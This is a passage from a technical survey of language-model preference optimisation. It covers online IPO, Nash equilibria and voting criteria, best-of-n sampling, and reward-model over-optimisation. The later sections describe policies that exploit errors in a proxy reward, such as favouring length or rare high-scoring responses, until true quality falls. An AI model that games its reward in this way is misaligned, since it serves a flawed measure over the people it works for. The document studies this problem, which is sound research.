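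*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that IPO reaches the same policy if both responses in each training pair are sampled from the current policy. This online version of IPO has a preference model label each pair and applies the usual squared loss without differentiating through the sampling. The policy can stop changing only when it equals the IPO target for its own samples, which is the condition in the equation above. In expectation, each update is also the same as in self-play, where a policy is trained by gradient ascent on its payoff against a frozen copy of itself.

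Switching to fresh samples can change the winner. The table shows the targets for the 60/40 example with a uniform reference policy.

| Target | X | Y | Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raters' first choices | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| RLHF or DPO, β = 1 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| RLHF or DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0000002 |
| IPO with uniform sampling, β = 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Online IPO, β = 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
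| Nash policy, no penalty | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under uniform sampling, Y's many wins over Z raise its score. Once the policy rarely produces Z, those wins have little effect, and X ranks above Y because a majority prefers it.

Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the current policy against a mixture proportional to π^(1−m)·π_ref^m. They prove that for tabular policies, with m shrinking along with the step size, the latest policy converges to the equilibrium. In many older algorithms only the average of all past policies converges, and storing all those policies would be impractical for language models. The gradient version that Calandriello and colleagues study can use a fixed m. At m = 0 this version is self-play and stops at the same policy as online IPO. With a larger m, the stopping condition uses win rates against the mixture, so the stopping point moves away from the equilibrium.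 At m = 1 the stopping point is the IPO target with π_ref as the comparison policy, which is the fourth row of the table in this example.

Calandriello and colleagues show that, under the Bradley-Terry model, the RLHF target remains a stationary point when DPO uses fresh samples (online DPO). With two responses, online DPO and online IPO stop at the same policy only if people are evenly split. If 80% prefer one response, the reference policy is uniform and β = 0.1, the odds that the policy gives the preferred response are about 20 to 1 for online IPO and about a million to 1 for online DPO.

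### Which voting criteria can a target meet?

A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response in a head-to-head majority vote. A method is Condorcet consistent if its policy gives that response whenever one exists. RLHF fails this test in the 60/40 example, where X is the Condorcet winner. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the response with the highest reward is the Condorcet winner, so RLHF without a KL penalty is Condorcet consistent.

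Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, ask which payoffs make the unpenalised game Condorcet consistent. They replace the win probability t with a function Ψ(t) and assume that no vote is exactly tied. The game is then consistent if and only if Ψ(t) is at least Ψ(½) whenever t is above ½, and below Ψ(½) whenever t is below ½. A preference model can therefore misjudge the size of every majority without changing the result, as long as it gets each winner right. In a close vote, however, a small error can reverse the winner and move all of the policy's probability to another response.

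The Smith set extends the idea of a Condorcet winner, a response that beats all the others, to cases where no such response exists. It is the smallest group of responses that each beat everything outside it. If three responses form a cycle and all beat a fourth, the Smith set is those three. Shi, Liu and colleagues prove that, if Ψ is continuous at ½, the policy that solves the game never produces a response outside the Smith set if and only if Ψ also satisfies Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½). Under this condition, the policy mixes several responses whenever there is no Condorcet winner. Both the win probability and its log-odds satisfy the condition. Some preference models in use don't, because their estimates for the two orders of a pair don't sum to one.

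A KL penalty weakens these guarantees. In the 60/40 example, the regularised equilibrium ranks X first only when β is below about 0.43. Above that, the policy stays close enough to uniform that Y's wins over Z put Y ahead. At any positive β, the policy also gives some probability to every response the reference policy can produce, so it never meets either criterion exactly.

When people disagree and a Condorcet winner exists, a policy cannot both always choose that winner and match the preference shares. If 60% of people prefer X and 40% prefer Y, choosing the winner means producing X every time, while matching the shares means producing it 60% of the time. Shi, Liu and colleagues prove that even if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, no smooth payoff computed from pairwise preferences guarantees a unique equilibrium that matches the shares.

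The theorem concerns games without a regulariser. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds payoff is r(y) − r(y′), and giving each player an entropy bonus with weight 1 makes the equilibrium proportional to exp(r(y)). This is Xiao and colleagues' matching policy, so the entropy term, rather than the contest between policies, reproduces the shares.

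## How close do trained models come to their targets, and does closeness help?

Nobody can directly measure how far a trained language model is from its target, but indirect evidence suggests that PPO in particular often falls well short. When the reward model is wrong, moving closer to the target may not improve the policy and can make it worse.

### Why the distance is hard to measure

Rearranging the gap identity gives the distance from a policy to its target:

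KL(π‖π*) = log Z − J(π)/β.

A developer can estimate J by sampling from the policy. Z is harder to estimate because it is a sum over every possible response, and Rafailov and colleagues say that estimating it takes a lot of computation. Z also equals the average of exp(r/β) over responses from the reference policy, so sampling works in principle. But at low β, a few rare responses with high rewards can account for almost all of that average.

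In the running example at β = 0.1, the highest possible J is 1.77. A sample of 20 responses from the reference policy has a 12% chance of missing C, in which case the estimated maximum is about 0.89. The true π* would score about twice this estimate. Missing the best responses makes the estimate of log Z too low, so a trained policy looks closer to its target than it is.

Comparing two policies' distances from π* is easier than measuring either distance, because log Z cancels if the policies share a reward, β and reference policy. The policy with the higher J is then closer to π*. But J includes the KL from the reference policy, which has to be estimated. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, warn that a policy trained against such an estimate may exploit its errors. They also found large differences in response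 length that the estimated KL didn't reflect.

Tasks with about a hundred possible responses avoid these problems because a computer can sum Z exactly. In the simulations described earlier, policies trained on such tasks matched the distributions predicted by the formulas. For real language models, researchers usually track reward and KL during training and compare the curve with that of another method, often best-of-n sampling, because its distribution is known.

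### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n draws n responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest reward. It needs no training, but every answer requires generating n samples.

Its KL from the reference policy has a simple formula. For each response, let u be the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher. If ties are negligible, u is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single sample and has density n·u^(n−1) for the best of n. The KL is the average of the log of that density, and the average of log u is −1/n, so

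KL = log n + (n − 1)·E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Many papers treat this as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is only an upper bound, because the same response can appear more than once among the n samples. The table applies the paper's exact distribution to the running example. The frontier column gives the highest average reward any policy can have at the same KL.

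| n | A | B | C | Average reward | Frontier | KL | log n − (n−1)/n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.360 | 0.450 | 0.190 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.130 | 0.527 | 0.344 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.017 | 0.414 | 0.570 | 1.55 | 1.59 | 1.06 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 0.0003 | 0.185 | 0.815 | 1.81 | 1.82 | 1.62 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.29 | 3.17 |

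The true KL can't exceed 2.30, the KL of always answering C, but the formula keeps growing with n. The error is negligible when every response is improbable. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is about two millionths of a nat for n = 100 and δ = 10^−10. The error is larger for prompts with a short, obvious answer. For "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found the formula clearly too high once n reached about 20. Published curves that rely on the formula therefore make best-of-n look slightly worse than it is.

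Best-of-n stays close to the frontier throughout the table, but its distribution can differ from π*. Best-of-8 answers B 41% of the time, while the tilted distribution with the same KL answers B 27% of the time. Beirami and colleagues found the same pattern in a three-response example, where very different distributions had nearly identical trade-offs. Closeness to the frontier is therefore weak evidence about which responses a policy gives.

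Gui and colleagues measure quality by the win rate against the reference policy. When ties are negligible, best-of-n wins n/(n + 1) of the time. The policy with the highest win rate at a given KL is the reference policy reweighted by exp(c·u), where the constant c depends on the KL. IPO has the same target when the comparison policy is π_ref and the higher-reward response always wins. At the KL of best-of-2, the highest possible win rate is 67.6%, compared with 66.7% for best-of-2. The gap shrinks as n grows.

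The result doesn't always hold for average reward. Suppose one response in a million has a reward of 100 and all others have rewards between 0 and 1. Best-of-4 returns that response about four times in a million, which adds about 0.0004 to the average reward. A policy that returns it 5% of the time adds about 5, with a KL of only 0.49 nats.

The number of samples also limits how far best-of-n can move from the reference model. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) compares best-of-n with the tilted distribution for long outputs, using the KL bound above in its proof. In this setting, log n has to grow in proportion to length. At 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token response has a KL of 10 nats, which takes about 60,000 samples.

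Developers can avoid generating n responses per prompt at deployment by training a model to imitate best-of-n. They can sample this target directly, which is unusual, and supervised training on the winning responses has best-of-n as its exact optimum. Gui and colleagues nevertheless found that this method improved only marginally on the reference model, and they describe it as data-inefficient. They did much better by adding a loss that contrasts the best of the n samples with the worst. Both losses have the same optimum, so the difference in results must come from training.

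### The sentiment experiment

The DPO paper's experiment with film reviews is the best-known attempt to measure how well different methods optimise the RLHF objective. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-large on reviews, sampled continuations and used a sentiment classifier to label the more positive one in each pair as preferred. They then did 22 training runs using several methods.

The researchers varied how strongly each method limited changes to the policy. They set β to 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 5 for DPO, and the target KL to 3, 6, 9 or 12 nats for PPO. They also used four settings for a method that raises the probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones, and different random seeds for supervised training on preferred responses. Every 100 steps, they measured the average true reward and the KL from the reference policy.

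DPO had the highest reward at every KL value. Two of the PPO versions it beat used the classifier itself as the reward, and one of these also had normalised rewards and extra tuning.

When PPO is trained on the true reward, its target lies on the reward-KL frontier. If DPO scores higher at the same KL, PPO can't have reached its target, and a better optimiser could close the gap without any change to PPO's objective.

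The labels used for DPO came from a classifier that always preferred the text it scored higher, so they had none of the randomness that the Bradley-Terry model assumes. With unlimited labels of this kind, DPO's loss keeps falling as the policy gets closer to always producing the highest-scoring text, whatever β is. The policies with good trade-offs at moderate KL therefore hadn't reached that limit. β affected their path and speed toward it, but the measured curve isn't a set of DPO optima.

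The same paper reported that GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. These experiments date from 2023 and used models of at most 6 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues later found that a carefully tuned PPO usually beat DPO, which shows how much such rankings depend on the implementation.

### Online and offline training

Online methods train on samples from the current policy, while offline methods train on a fixed set of responses. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), from Google DeepMind, reports a clear advantage for online methods. Of the several explanations tested in its experiments, neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could account for the gap by itself.

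The paper also found that offline training produced policies that were better at picking the preferred response in a pair, while online training produced policies that were better at generating good responses. If the two kinds of method share the target π*, this suggests that neither had reached it. The implicit reward of π* predicts preferences as well as any policy's can, and π* has the highest J, so a policy at the target couldn't do worse than the other on either test, provided that the tests measure implicit reward and J.

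The split is possible because the DPO loss scores only the responses in the dataset.

The 2025 experiments by Swamy and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues, discussed earlier, gave more mixed results. Sampling from the current policy often helps, but the benefit depends on which other part of the system is limiting performance.

### Optimising an imperfect reward

In practice, the policy is trained on a learned reward, and past some point a higher learned reward can come with a lower true reward. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

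Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured overoptimisation by replacing human raters with a "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels and optimised policies against the proxies with PPO or best-of-n. This setup let them score every policy with the gold model.

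The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: d·(a − b·d)

PPO: d·(a − b·log d).

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. By these formulas, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and d = exp(a/b − 1) for PPO. It falls back to zero at 4 times the peak's KL for best-of-n and about 7.4 times for PPO.

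Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, a KL of about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more labels gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

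PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach a given proxy score. Some of its changes to the policy evidently added KL without adding reward, leaving it below the frontier of reward against KL. The two methods looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score, though PPO's gold score reached a higher peak. A given KL therefore doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation for both methods.

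### A KL penalty that brought no true gain

Most of Gao and colleagues' PPO runs had no KL penalty. When they added one, the policies earned a higher proxy score at a given KL, so they were closer to the frontier for the reward they were trained on. But the gold score at that KL didn't measurably change. The penalty only made training settle at a lower KL, much as stopping early would have done.

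In these runs, approximating the target more closely raised the proxy score but not the true reward. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and it comes from one set-up with GPT-3 models, so it doesn't show that a KL penalty never helps.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the PPO formula to results from DPO-like methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score. The formula fitted the data well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Correcting for response length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate, but it didn't stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and policies held to a smaller KL, relied more on simple features such as length.

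GPT-4 is an imperfect judge. In the original DPO experiments, it chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, unless the prompt also included an instruction to consider conciseness.

### Why the true reward stops rising

Part of the curve follows from the tilted distribution. Suppose the proxy scores of the reference policy's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation s. The target at β then has an average score higher by s²/β, at a KL of s²/(2β²), so the gain is

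s·√(2·KL).

This explains why scores rise with the square root of KL, but not why the true reward eventually falls. Gao and colleagues show that if proxy errors are normally distributed and independent of true quality, a fixed share of any gain in proxy score is real. That share is half when quality and noise have equal variances. The true reward is then lower than the proxy score, but it never declines.

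They attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, a recent follow-up, examines how the amount of data affects the point where gains end.

In the follow-up, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

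σ·√(2·min(KL, log(1 + 2pM))).

M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of true rewards, and p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. Once the KL exceeds the logarithm, only more data can raise the limit. The logarithm grows slowly, so with p = 1, increasing M from a thousand to a million raises the limit by 38%.

This theorem rests on a simple model that treats the rewards of different responses as independent, so a label on one response gives no information about a similar one. The model also explains a plateau in true reward better than a decline. Its proxy is the expected true reward given the labels, so the average true reward always equals the average proxy score. Over-optimisation in the strict sense, where true reward falls as the proxy score rises, requires a reward model that is overconfident about unfamiliar responses.

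The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The highest gold score from best-of-n grew almost linearly with √(log M) as M, the number of labelled comparisons, rose from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%, a difference too small to show which fits better. For the larger proxies, the square root fit better when the labels had no noise. Because each extra batch of comparisons came from new prompts, the trend may be due as much to a wider range of prompts as to the number of labels.

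Aouad and colleagues approximated π* without training any policies, by reweighting 8,192 responses per prompt from the reference model. This gave almost the same trend as best-of-n. The limit on true reward therefore applies to the target itself, so a better training algorithm wouldn't remove it.

### When errors have heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the rewards of the reference policy's responses are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL from the reference policy is as close to zero as one likes.

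The policy almost always behaves like the reference policy, but occasionally gives a response with an enormous reward. If the chance of a reward above t under the reference policy is t^−3, rewards above 1,000 have a probability of one in a billion. Raising that probability to 1% adds about 15 to the average reward and 0.15 nats to the KL divergence. Raising the chance of a reward above a million to one in 100,000 also adds about 15 to the average reward, but only 0.0003 nats to the divergence. If the tail were exponential, with probability e^−t, each change would add about 10 nats.

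If the extreme rewards are errors and true quality has a light tail, such a policy is no better than the reference policy, despite its huge score. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. No value of β prevents it, because Z is infinite for every β, which means that π* doesn't exist and J has no maximum.

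The opposite happens when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. If quality has no upper limit, the average true quality of π* then grows without bound as β approaches zero.

Real reward models give finite scores to a finite number of texts, so their score distributions can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but they could look heavy-tailed over the range that matters. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The distributions looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling on random tokens.

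They also searched for token sequences with unusually high Starling scores. Producing the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. This is reassuring about that model, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. Results from two small models from 2024 or earlier are also weak evidence about current ones.

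Light tails don't explain Gao and colleagues' results, where true reward did fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors there depended on true quality. They give an example in which quality is normally distributed with variance 1, and the proxy is exact except for responses of middling quality (between −1 and 1), whose errors average zero and have variance 4. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling responses with lucky errors. However strict the selection, average quality approaches 1 and goes no higher. (They give the limit as 0, but among middling responses the better ones need less luck.)

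### What a larger β can protect against

A larger β limits how much the target can favour any one response. Since Z is at least exp(r̄/β), where r̄ is the reference policy's average score,

π*(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ exp((r(y) − r̄)/β).

This protects against moderate errors on rare responses. Suppose we add a fourth response, D, to the running example, with a reference probability of 0.001, and reduce A's probability by the same amount. D's true reward is −2, but the reward model scores it as 4.

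| β | Probability of D | Proxy reward | True reward | KL from π_ref |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very large | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.025 | 1.14 | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| 0.67 | 0.093 | 1.60 | 1.05 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.265 | 2.23 | 0.64 | 2.03 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 4.00 | −2.00 | 6.91 |

Every row is an exact optimum, so poor training can't explain why the true reward rises and then falls. A run at β = 0.1 that stopped early might well be better than one that reached its target. The peak can't be located from the proxy reward, so finding it requires new judgements of quality.

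As with χPO, this protection has a drawback. If D's score of 4 were correct, the same large β would keep the policy from favoring a very good answer.

Errors on common responses, however, can do harm even when the KL is small. If the reward model in the three-response example gives A, the worst response, a score of 3, then at β = 1 the target puts 89% of its probability on A. The true reward falls from 0.5 to 0.17 at a KL of only 0.22 nats. Raising β to 2 gives a true reward of 0.30. The target is worse than the reference policy at every β, because the reward model gives higher scores to the wrong responses among those the reference policy already produces.

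A small KL does limit the damage, whatever the errors are. By Pinsker's inequality, the average true reward can fall by at most W·√(KL/2), where W is the difference between the highest and lowest true rewards. In the last example the limit is 0.66 and the actual fall is 0.33. At 2 nats the limit reaches W and stops being useful, because the average can't fall by more than W anyway. The summarisation models that Song and colleagues trained with DPO and HyPO were 69 and 49 nats from their reference policy, respectively.
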